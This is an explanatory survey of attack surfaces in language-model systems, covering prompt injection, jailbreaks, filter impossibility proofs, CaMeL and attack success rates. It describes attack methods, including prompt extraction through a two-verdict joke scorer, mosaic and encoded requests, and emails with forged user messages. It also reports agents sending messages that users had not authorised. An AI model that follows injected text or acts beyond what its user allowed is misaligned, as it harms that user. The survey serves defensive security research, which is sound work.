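# Attack surfaces of large language model systems and why new vulnerability classes are hard to list in advance

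## What an attack surface is and how a language model changes it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies build LLMs into larger systems such as customer-service assistants, coding tools and programs that answer a person's email. The attack surface of a system is all the points and channels through which an attacker can influence it or take information from it. Security engineers developed the idea for ordinary software, where it helps them compare similar products, but it applies only partly to language models. An engineer can still list the places where outside text enters the system, but predicting what that text will do there is much harder. People have repeatedly discovered whole kinds of attack only after the features they exploit were in wide use. Anyone judging whether a system is safe enough to release therefore needs to know how complete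 a list of possible attacks can be.

### The parts of a language model system

The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training on a great deal of text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

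A model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once, whoever wrote it. This includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the user's message. Many systems add retrieval, a search step that finds relevant documents and copies passages into the context window. Some add memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and pastes into a later one. Tools are functions such as "search the web" or "send this email". To use one, the model writes the function's name in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the function and pastes the result into the context window. A model that acts through tools over several steps is an agent.

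A language model only produces text, and the software around it carries out any actions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) centre their account on this distinction in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*. When a chatbot with no access to other systems fails, it produces bad text, but the same failure in a system with access to files or a mailbox has effects outside the conversation. They sort attacks by eight stages in a system's life, from the collection of training data to maintenance after release.

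### Flaws, classes and catalogues

The word "vulnerability" can refer to an individual flaw or a whole class of flaws. An individual flaw is one mistake in one product, such as a search box on a shop's website that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A vulnerability class is a kind of weakness that many flaws share. The search box flaw belongs to the class called SQL injection. A threat catalogue is a published list of attack types or weaknesses that organisations use to plan tests and assess risk. The security project OWASP publishes one for LLM applications. Finding another flaw in a known class is routine because the tester knows what to look for, but test plans don't cover a class that is new.

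Early attempts to measure attack surfaces started from lists of known attacks. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, recount how Michael Howard of Microsoft began with the features of Windows that attackers had often used. He and two colleagues settled on twenty, weighted them by expert judgement and scored seven versions of Windows. Manadhata and Wing then tried the method on Linux, sorting what they found in public vulnerability bulletins into fourteen features, but could find no systematic way to set the weights. Such a list also includes only what attackers have already thought of. Manadhata and Wing therefore decided to count something that does not depend on the history of attacks.

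### Manadhata and Wing's definition

Under one formal definition, a system's attack surface consists of the resources an attacker could use to send data into the system or get data out of it. Entry points are functions that receive data from outside, either directly from a user, another system or a stored file, or indirectly through other functions. Exit points are functions that send data out, directly or through other functions. Channels are the means of connection, such as network sockets. Untrusted data items are stored items, such as files or database records, that the system reads or writes and an attacker can also reach. Manadhata and Wing group the entry and exit points together as M, call the channels C and the untrusted data items I, and write the attack surface as the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩. It is defined relative to a stated environment, which includes the attacker, the shared data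 store and the neighbouring systems.

They use this to prove a modest theorem. If system A has every resource in the attack surface of a similar system B and at least one more, and the two are otherwise equal, then attacks(A) ⊃ attacks(B). This means an attacker can try on A everything they could try on B, plus at least one thing they could not. The theorem holds because any run of B is also a possible run of A, and the extra resource allows at least one run that is impossible on B.

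But in the theorem, an attack is any run in which data crosses the boundary, including a customer's ordinary login. To separate harmful runs from harmless ones, Manadhata and Wing need a specification. In their model, it gives the conditions that must hold before and after each function runs. An error is behaviour that differs from the specification, and a vulnerability is an error an attacker can exploit.

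In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) applied the method to two real mail servers of similar length, Cyrus and Courier. Their table gives 147 entry and exit points for Cyrus and 229 for Courier (239 in their text). They warn that a bare count misleads, because a function that runs with full control of the machine is more useful to an attacker than one that does not. So they weight each resource by the damage it allows, divided by the effort needed to access it. On their scale, a function with full control scores 5 if anyone can reach it without logging in and 5/3 if it requires a login.

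### An email assistant, counted

Take an imaginary assistant that reads its user's mail, searches the web, remembers past sessions and sends replies. Suppose the model runs on the same machine as the rest of the software. A coarse count, with one row for each job the software does, comes out like this:

| Job | Kind | Who can write or see the text |
|---|---|---|
| Take the user's request | Entry | The user |
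| Fetch new mail | Entry | Anyone who knows the address |
| Fetch search results and web pages | Entry | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Load notes from past sessions | Entry | Anyone whose text shaped an earlier session |
| Show an answer | Exit | The user |
| Send a reply | Exit | Any recipient |
| Send a search query or page request | Exit | The search service, the owner of the site |
| Save notes | Exit | Later sessions |

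Three channels (to the user, the mail server and the web) and two untrusted data items (the mailbox and the file of notes) bring these eight resources to thirteen. There would be a few more if another company hosted the model. This is the conventional way to count. In *CQE-9226*, MITRE, an American research organisation that maintains registers of software weaknesses, likewise describes the usual measure as the number of input and output points an untrusted party can use.

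This list is easy to make and useful, because it shows that strangers can write into at least two of the four entries. But it doesn't show how the entries and exits connect. In an ordinary mail program, the code that fetches a message passes it to the code that displays it, and a stranger's message can trigger the "send" function only if the programmer built a path between them. The assistant puts all four kinds of incoming text into one context window, and the model's output can trigger any of the four exits. That makes sixteen routes from entry to exit, and the developer probably had only some of them in mind. Several can take days. For example, a message that arrives on Monday can shape a saved note, which then shapes a reply on Thursday.

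The count also doesn't measure what the inputs mean. Suppose two short messages arrive in plain English. One asks the user for a meeting. The other contains a sentence asking the assistant to forward some private mail. The function that fetches mail handles both as strings of characters, and both satisfy any condition an engineer could sensibly write for that function. Whether harm follows depends on how the model interprets the sentence. The developer would like a rule such as "act on the user's instructions and treat mail as information", but the user may well say "do what Anna asks in her message", and then the assistant should treat her message as instructions. Nobody has a formal condition that separates these cases. Without one, the definition of a vulnerability as a departure from specification is very hard to apply.

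Ordinary software seldom meets that standard either. Manadhata and Wing concede that developers rarely write formal specifications, that the assumptions behind those specifications change, and that nobody knows future vulnerabilities. But a programmer can find out what a function does with a percent sign by reading its code, while a model's weights contain no comparable passage to read.

Exit points can be misjudged in the same way. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an article for the security firm NCC Group (nccdavid, 2024), describes a system that takes a joke from a visitor and returns one of two verdicts, funny or unfunny. An attacker can use even this seemingly harmless output to recover the hidden system prompt. The attacker submits text that keeps the same two verdicts but changes their meaning, so that "funny" now means the prompt begins with a letter in the first half of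 the alphabet. Repeated questions narrow down each letter in turn until the attacker has rebuilt the prompt, with some errors because models sometimes make things up.

nccdavid draws a blunt conclusion: treat the model itself as a potential attacker, and give it access to nothing that an attacker should not have. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reasons much the same way about tools. The designer should assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct use of them. Here the conventional count earns its keep, because a list of exits and privileges puts a ceiling on the damage even when nobody can predict which text will cause it. For the email assistant the ceiling is uncomfortably high, since the worst case is a stranger who can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone in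 the user's name.

The ceiling also covers only what is on the list. Manadhata and colleagues state that their metric leaves out side channels, which leak information through by-products of operation such as timing or message size. For example, someone who watches the assistant's encrypted traffic uses none of the four exits. An attacker who plants text in the model's training data acts before the assistant exists, so a count of the running system will not include that attack either.

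### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and SQL injection

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that makes a model depart from what its user or developer asked. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in content the model processes, such as a message or web page. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The name dates from 2022 and is borrowed from SQL injection, though the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two differ.

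SQL is the language programs use to query databases. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, by a hacker who wrote as rain.forest.puppy (1998), is an early public account of the attack now called SQL injection. A web page asks for a phone number, and the program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. If the visitor types a number and then a second command, the database runs both. One of the Microsoft page formats he examined had a partial defence, which doubled every quotation mark a visitor typed so that the database would treat it as part of the text. But SQL doesn't put quotation marks around numbers, so an attacker could inject a command through a numeric field without needing to type one.

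The parameterised query addresses the cause by keeping code and data separate. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately as a value. The database never treats that text as a command, whatever characters it contains, so the programmer does not have to foresee any attack strings.

A language model receives instructions and data as tokens in one sequence and uses them all to predict the next token. Developers can put marks around untrusted text or train the model to give priority to the system prompt. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but he argues that the underlying technology still does not separate instructions from data. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. This is an engineering argument based on how current models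 work, and it would take a formal proof to settle whether the separation is possible in principle. The argument does explain why he distrusts filters that block known attack phrases, since attackers can reword a request in endless ways.

He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. One rule he recommends is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the email assistant could not search the mailbox or send anything while a stranger's message is in its context window. That would block most of the dangerous routes, but it would also stop the assistant from answering strangers by itself, which is a good part of what its user wanted.

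A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaks, which bypass a safety policy, from prompt injections, which get attacker-controlled content treated as instructions. The categories overlap, because an injected instruction may be meant to jailbreak the model, but they call for different remedies. In the typical jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who is entitled to give instructions. Even a perfect counterpart of the parameterised query would therefore not prevent it, because the user's text is already where instructions belong and the model has to judge the request itself.

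A model can also reintroduce old classes of vulnerability. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang count SQL injection among LLM vulnerabilities when a model writes database commands from plain-language requests. A parameterised query protects the values in a command, but here the model writes the command itself.

### Late discovery in ordinary software

People keep finding new classes of attack on language models after release, but ordinary software has the same history. For example, rain.forest.puppy found SQL injection in common, commercially deployed Microsoft products. By his account, a colleague reported it and Microsoft answered that it was not a problem. He published the remedy along with the attack, advising readers to pass user input as parameters. Yet David C puts the peak of SQL injection attacks at around 2010, more than a decade later. He adds that websites now rarely have the flaw, but this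 may be too optimistic, since in March 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA still described the class as prevalent.

Format strings are an even better comparison, because the standard for the C programming language had always documented the dangerous behaviour. In C, the function printf prints text, and its first argument is a format string, a template in which percent signs introduce directives. For many years, programmers who only wanted to print a piece of text often passed the text itself as the template, because this worked and saved typing. But an attacker who supplies the text can put directives into it. One directive, %n, writes a number into the computer's memory, and with some care an attacker can use it to take over the program.

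*FormatGuard* (Cowan, Barringer and colleagues, 2001) traces how format string vulnerabilities came to light. Tymm Twillman found the first known case in September 1999 while auditing a file-transfer server, and published it that month. Hardly anyone drew the general lesson. Others wrote a few more exploits but did not release them at once, and wide recognition came only in June 2000, after a similar hole turned up in another file-transfer server. *Detecting Format String Vulnerabilities* reports that within about a year of the discovery, security experts had identified these flaws in dozens of widely deployed, security-critical systems. Anyone could already have counted those programs' entry points, but people had not considered that a print function might be interpreting its input.

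Late discovery alone does not set language models apart. The better contrast is with what happened after June 2000, when people who had seen the problem could state it in a sentence (never let an outsider supply the template) and a machine could check for it. Cowan and colleagues built a defence that counts the directives in the template and stops the program if they outnumber the values to print. By October 2000 it was running on their company's own servers. It stopped six of eight real exploits. The other two got through because the programs they targeted used print functions from outside the standard library, which the defence did not cover.

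## Formal results on complete defences and complete lists

Programmers could reduce the format string problem to one rule that a machine can check. Since 2023, several research groups have published proofs that, under the assumptions they state, nothing comparable can fully protect a language model. The proofs bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that no finite list covers all harmful inputs, that no filter stops them all, and that no rule always separates instructions from data.

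Even if all three were true without exception, they would not show that the number of vulnerability classes is unbounded. SQL injection is a single class with infinitely many attack strings, and programmers prevent it without listing any of them. Proving that the number of classes is unbounded would first require defining when two attacks belong to different classes, which none of the papers below attempts.

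It is easy to show that nobody can write out a complete list of attacks. An attacker can translate a request, misspell it or put it in a story, and every version is a new string. A context window of fixed size admits only finitely many texts, so a complete list exists in principle, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of exactly 100 tokens, which is far too many to write out. Developers therefore rely on training and filters, which have to generalise from the examples people have collected to inputs nobody has seen. Most of the proofs are about how well they can do this.

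### Prompting a rare behaviour

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful output rare without ruling it out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions rarity is weak protection against someone who can choose the prompt. They treat the model's output before any prompt as a mixture of two sources of text:

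P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a source that behaves badly in some respect, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the bad source's share. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

The proof needs two conditions. Text from P₋ must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes first. The two sources must also stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must on average favour P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed margin β, however long the text already is. (In technical terms, β is a lower bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence per sentence.)

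An attacker then feeds the model sentences typical of P₋. A prompt shifts the mixture towards whichever source would more probably have produced it, so each of these sentences multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β. After enough of them P₋ dominates, however small α was. Wolf and colleagues show that some prompt of this length, counted in sentences, brings the average score below γ + ε:

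(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If β = 5, the low end of the paper's estimated range for real models, ε = 0.1, and α is one in a million, the formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Better training that cut α by another factor of a million would add fewer than three sentences. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour helps more, because the length in the guarantee grows in proportion to the system prompt's.

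The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from Meta. Nobody can extract the bad component of a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences, close to what the fitted formula predicted. A system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times smaller in the version of the model without safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

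The theorem applies only where the bad behaviour comes from a coherent source that stays distinct as the text grows, which is the condition on β. If the difference between the sources faded quickly enough, the odds would stop moving and the argument would fail. A common summary of the theorem, that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be prompted, omits this condition. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string, so the summary wrongly extends the theorem to almost any output.

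The theorem also concerns a model on its own, without a separate filter. Such a filter might easily detect the prompts used in the experiment, which were several sentences of the unwanted behaviour itself. Every prompt that the proof constructs belongs to one familiar class of attack, text that draws the model into a bad role, so the theorem does not help predict other classes.

### Filters that judge meaning

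Providers often place filters around a model to block forbidden inputs or outputs, and many of these filters are language models that judge what a text means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can be complete. Suppose a filter has to block every program that acts as a virus. A theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953 shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Detecting viruses is therefore undecidable, so every filter will misjudge some program or fail to reach an answer.

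Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply here, because it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, while real computers and outputs are bounded. They point instead to virus detection, where the same task has long been hard in practice, especially when virus writers try to evade detection.

They have another impossibility result that does cover texts of bounded length. A user who holds the key to a private code can ask the model to answer in it. A forbidden text is still forbidden after encoding if its reader can decode it. But for any harmless text, such as a soup recipe, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that recipe. A filter that sees only the recipe cannot rule this out. If it must block everything that might be an encoded forbidden text, it must block every output. The only other consistent choice is to allow everything.

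This result covers the worst case, allows no error, and assumes a model that can apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues accept that models often made mistakes at such tasks, though a model with a tool for running programs might manage. A filter can also refuse the gibberish that simple ciphers produce, with little effect on ordinary users. The theorem also assumes that the filter never sees the prompt. A filter that does see it might find the code there, and then the strict result would no longer apply, although the undecidability problem would remain.

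Their other attack uses neither encoded nor forbidden text. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists of functions that are ordinary individually. A user who knows how they fit together can request each in a separate conversation and assemble them afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. A list of harmful inputs could not include them, because no single prompt is harmful. The attack is limited in practice because the user must already know the program's structure, and working that out is sometimes most of the effort.

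Even a filter that permits only two different outputs leaks information. The user lets one output stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for a forbidden text one bit at a time. The attack on the joke-scoring system worked this way, using the verdicts "funny" and "unfunny" to reveal a hidden prompt. Under these assumptions, an output filter is safe only if it permits a single output, which makes the model useless. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat this as a security problem and control who can reach which data and tools, as David C and nccdavid also recommend.

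### The Defense Trilemma in one dimension

Some defences rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that such a filter cannot have three desirable properties at once. Their theorem is about abstract spaces, but the idea can be illustrated on a line.

Let each prompt be a point x between 0 and 1, with harm score f(x) = x, and call a prompt safe if its score is below 0.5. A filter D maps each prompt to a prompt. The designer wants D to be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and to leave safe prompts unchanged, so that D(x) = x for every x below 0.5. The designer also wants D to be complete, meaning that D(x) scores below 0.5 for every x.

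If the filter receives the prompts 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, and so on, it returns each one unchanged because each is safe. The outputs therefore approach 0.5, as the inputs do. Since D is continuous, D(0.5) must equal the limit of these outputs, which is 0.5. That output has a score of exactly 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the filter is not complete.

The proof is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues have also had a computer check the general version. But the failure can be limited to a single point. Suppose a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and applies D(x) = 1 − x to every x from 0.5 upwards, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This filter is continuous and makes every prompt above the threshold safe. It fails only at x = 0.5, because D(0.5) is still 0.5.

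Whether that point matters depends on where the designer puts the threshold. If a score of 0.5 corresponds to a polite refusal, letting it through does no harm, as Bhatt and colleagues note. Their stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold when G > ℓ(K + 1). Here G is how steeply the harm score rises at the boundary, ℓ is the most that the score changes per unit of distance when the filter moves a prompt, and K is the most by which the filter stretches the distance between two prompts. In the example above all three equal 1, so the condition becomes 1 > 2 and the theorem does not apply.

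A more serious difficulty is that text is discrete. Changing a prompt means changing at least one token, so a sequence of different prompts cannot get arbitrarily close to a given prompt. Every function on a set of isolated points is continuous, so continuity places no constraint on a filter and the proof cannot rely on it. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of observations, and that the theorem holds for every such surface. The theorem does hold for the surface, but a real filter handles only the prompts, and its output can change abruptly from one prompt to the next.

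Bhatt and colleagues also offer a version for finite sets. Any filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe must send two different prompts to the same output, because it turns an unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt s and leaves s as it is. This loses information, but as they acknowledge, the filter's purpose is to remove the attacker's text. For finite sets, a complete filter can therefore preserve all safe prompts by replacing every unsafe prompt with a harmless one.

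The paper that proves the trilemma also simulates filters on prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. It places the prompts on a grid according to how indirectly each one asks for unsafe content and how much it invokes authority. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were unsafe. A simulated filter that could move a prompt by one step on the grid left 55 unsafe, and one that could move it by eight steps left none. These filters are discontinuous, so the theorem does not cover them. They could also look up every cell's harm score in a table that no real filter has. In practice, the hard part is recognising which prompts are harmful, and the trilemma assumes this is already known.

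The theorem does not cover safety training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters, human review, or classifiers that reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. It therefore adds rather little evidence that a complete defence of any kind is impossible.

### Two situations an agent cannot tell apart

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that building a model that separates instructions from data would not be enough to prevent these attacks. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden instruction, and the right response depends on whether the claim is true.

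They turn this into a theorem about two situations. In one, the head of department did approve the refund and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker invented the approval and the agent should not pay. The agent has run every available check and has exactly the same information in both. Whatever its policy, it therefore pays with the same probability p in both. Its chance of paying the attacker is p, and its chance of refusing the honest employee is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

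The theorem is valid, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state. A phone call to the head of department would make the two situations different, and the theorem would no longer apply. They also argue informally that such pairs will become common as agents work with less supervision, because an attacker can invent an open-ended range of stories and each method of checking covers only some of them.

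This is plausible for an assistant with a broad remit but less convincing for one with a narrow task, where the designer doesn't have to check every story. If payment requires an entry in the approvals database, the agent can ignore any claim of approval in the email.

Their wider framework is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to actions and describe many known attacks as falsifying one of the five, as when a stranger's text is presented as a message from the system. Other attacks falsify none of the five and instead use arguments that the action is a good idea anyway. This is somewhat encouraging for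 anyone making a list, because although attackers can invent endless stories, a scheme with five or six headings might still cover a great many of them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the idea with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. One email in each pair contains a claim that someone has already authorised the user's assistant to act, while the other contains a neutral statement, for instance that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains stock phrases such as "ignore all instructions". Meta's classifiers Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had to pick out the emails with the authorisation claim. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless email. Random guessing would score 0.5.

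The test was hard for these classifiers, since developers train them on typical injection phrases and the emails had none. A classifier trained to spot claims of authority might well separate the two versions, but it would also flag every true claim, because the email does not show what the user has authorised.

Training the model to resist prompt injection did not help either. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign, a version with this extra training, replied to 88.2%. For neutral emails, the rates were 49.8% and 85.1%, so both models were bad at judging what the user had permitted even when the email made no false claim of authority.

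Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an automated attack on an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. A second copy of the model wrote emails to deceive the assistant in 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised any sending. In each scenario, the attacker had three independent runs of up to fifteen attempts and received feedback after every failure. It succeeded if the assistant called its send function even once. The attack worked in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the fixed emails from the earlier dataset. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with success rates of 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

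The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so trial and error explains only part of the jump. The attacker had instructions to prefer forging an earlier message from the user and quoting it further down the thread. This was the most common successful method, and it worked because the assistant treated the forged message as the user's own.

The set-up also made the assistant easier to deceive. Its system prompt instructed it to send messages when appropriate without asking the user first, which removed the simplest way to tell a real authorisation from a forged one. Searching the user's sent mail would also have exposed many of the forgeries. The experiment therefore shows how badly an agent can do without verification, but it is weaker evidence that verification would fail.

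Another of their experiments suggests that a little extra information can greatly reduce unauthorised actions. They wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asks for both an internal task that the user has authorised and a message to an outsider that the user has not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had also said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

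### The inseparability proof

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to settle the question by looking at how models are built. A model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The same token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. The model then processes all the embeddings together.

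They define a security property called semantic-faithful control, which requires decisions such as refusing a request, calling a tool or saving a memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on its encoding. A request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain English or in a trivial cipher.

Their argument against any guarantee of this property has three premises. First, untrusted text influences the model's decisions, as it must for the model to be useful. Second, the model cannot recover the origin of a piece of text from its internal states without error, because trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping states. Third, training covers only finitely many of the infinitely many possible encodings. They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared system can guarantee the property for all inputs.

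This is reasonable as a statement about guarantees, because correct behaviour on a finite set of examples does not certify correct behaviour elsewhere. But in the last step of the proof, Pant and colleagues infer that the property fails on some new encoding from the fact that a defence cannot guarantee the right result there. This does not follow. A program that learned to sort from a thousand examples may sort every list correctly, even though the examples do not prove that it will. The argument supports only the lack of a certificate, although the title of their main theorem and much of the surrounding text describe the result as an impossibility.

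Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. It lets decisions depend on the meaning of untrusted text, so a model could satisfy it perfectly and still act on every injected instruction, as long as it did so consistently across encodings. Pant and colleagues nevertheless conclude, as a corollary, that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented.

The premise that instruction and data embeddings overlap is partly an assumption. The paper proves overlap at the input, where it is obvious because instructions and data share words. In its samples, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the instruction vocabulary also appears in user text. For later internal states, which take context into account, the paper assumes overlap and offers measurements from Llama 3.1 8B. Its measure of the difference between the two groups rises from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 in an early layer,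 then falls to 0.76 in the last. These scores do not establish overlap, because two fully separable groups of points can still have a moderate score. The paper also compares collections of system prompts with collections of user messages, so the scores mix differences in origin with differences in subject.

Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time. The injected text changed the length and tone of the answers, but they accept that this does not count as a violation. Work by others gives them better evidence. In 2023, researchers used automated search to find meaningless strings that make several models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. This shows, without any theorem, that those particular models lack the property.

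Pant and colleagues exclude from their result models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts or block attention from one to the other. They also exclude systems in which a separate program outside the model decides whether to use a tool.

### CaMeL, a reply from architecture

CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, takes the last of these routes. It treats the model as a black box and restricts which data may influence which action, rather than trying to make the model immune to injected text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper about using the design in companies, describes a software layer that checks each tool call against a policy, taking into account where the data in the call came from. The plan for using tools is a short program in a restricted version of Python.

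Suppose the email assistant's user asks it to send Anna the time of the next free slot in the calendar, and the plan comes from this request alone. The program then has only two steps, looking up the slot and sending it to Anna. If the calendar entry contains a stranger's sentence about forwarding private mail, the program handles that sentence only as a value and has no step for forwarding anything. In another task, a stranger's message might supply an address for the reply. A policy can refuse any address from such a source, however the message is worded.

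The guarantee depends on the software recording the origin of data correctly and enforcing the policy. Under those conditions, data from a forbidden source cannot trigger or redirect a protected action, whatever it contains. This is much better than relying on a filter, because nobody has to foresee the wording of an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the design as more resilient to previously unseen injection tactics. The design is also more precise than a sandbox, which restricts a program to certain functions, so a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email containing secrets.

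None of the impossibility results rules this out. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt can change what a model writes, and CaMeL's design takes that into account. The trilemma concerns filters that rewrite prompts. The email assistant has only sixteen routes from entry to exit, so its designer can write a rule for each.

The guarantee depends on the software that enforces it, and the follow-up paper, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, identifies Python as a weakness. Python programs can change the type of a value as they run, jump to other code when an error occurs, and inspect and alter themselves. These features make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. The paper points to stricter languages that check information flow before a program runs.

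Cutting off all dependence on outside content makes a system less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such a system will ignore the head of department's approval even when it is real. The same problem arises when a user says "do what Anna asks in her message", because the steps depend on the message and nobody can set them in advance. Either the policy makes an exception for Anna, which anyone able to forge her mail can exploit, or the assistant has to stop and ask. The loss of usefulness may be small for routine tasks with known steps, but it grows with the freedom that makes agents attractive.

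CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible. An attacker can put a false figure into a field that the policy allows, such as the amount on an invoice. The design does not stop jailbreaks, because they come from the user, whose request it trusts. Its checks on tool calls do not prevent an eavesdropper from learning information from the timing of encrypted traffic. The policy covers only the sources and actions that its writers thought of. If they forget to label the file of saved notes, a sentence from a stranger's message can be saved there and later pass the check as the assistant's own note.

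## Tests of defences and public attack contests

CaMeL's guarantee comes from rules that ordinary software enforces. Training and filters offer no such guarantee, and most evidence of their strength comes from attacking them. Researchers try to break published defences, and contest organisers offer the public prize money for breaking a set of agents. Both groups usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal under stated test conditions.

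### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate depends as much on the test as on the system. Suppose testers attack 100 tasks with ten tries each and succeed exactly once on each of 20 tasks. The rate is 2% per try and 20% per task, and a developer could truthfully publish either. The rate also depends on what the attackers know about the defence, how much computing power they have and how many tries they are allowed.

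If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It is just under 10% for 10 tries and over 99% for 500. This matters for a system like the email assistant, because a stranger can send it a hundred messages for almost nothing.

Real tries are not independent, though, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. This makes the formula too pessimistic. Suppose 90% of tasks are immune and each try at any other task succeeds 10% of the time. One try at a random task then succeeds 1% of the time, but 100 tries at a random task produce at least one success only about 10% of the time, because extra tries don't help against an immune task.

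Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes benchmark results for single and repeated attacks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time with 15. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 15 would have been about 38%. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, which is lower than the rate for a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol.

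However, an attacker who sees how one message failed can write a better one, so later tries may be more likely to succeed than the first. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence under test.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used language models as both attacker and defender. In each of its 21 scenarios, the defender has a job, such as scoring vendors in an audit, and the attacker controls part of the text the defender reads. In the audit, the attacker wins if a particular vendor scores at least 70. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps a record of earlier ones, while the defender starts afresh each time. Someone who keeps writing to an assistant with no memory of previous messages is in roughly the same position as the attacker.

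Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a total of 945 battles. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0.0% of battles against Claude, 0.0% against GPT and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the cumulative success rates had reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. A developer who tested only one message per scenario would have seen no successful attacks on Claude or GPT.

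These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. Each defender faced 315 first-round attacks, and a true success rate of nearly 1% could still produce no successes in 315. At a rate of 1%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 14% of the time, which is more than the observed totals for Opus and GPT-5.4. A control on three of the scenarios gives better evidence. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's answers won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without this history won none of 36 with the same 15 attempts per battle.

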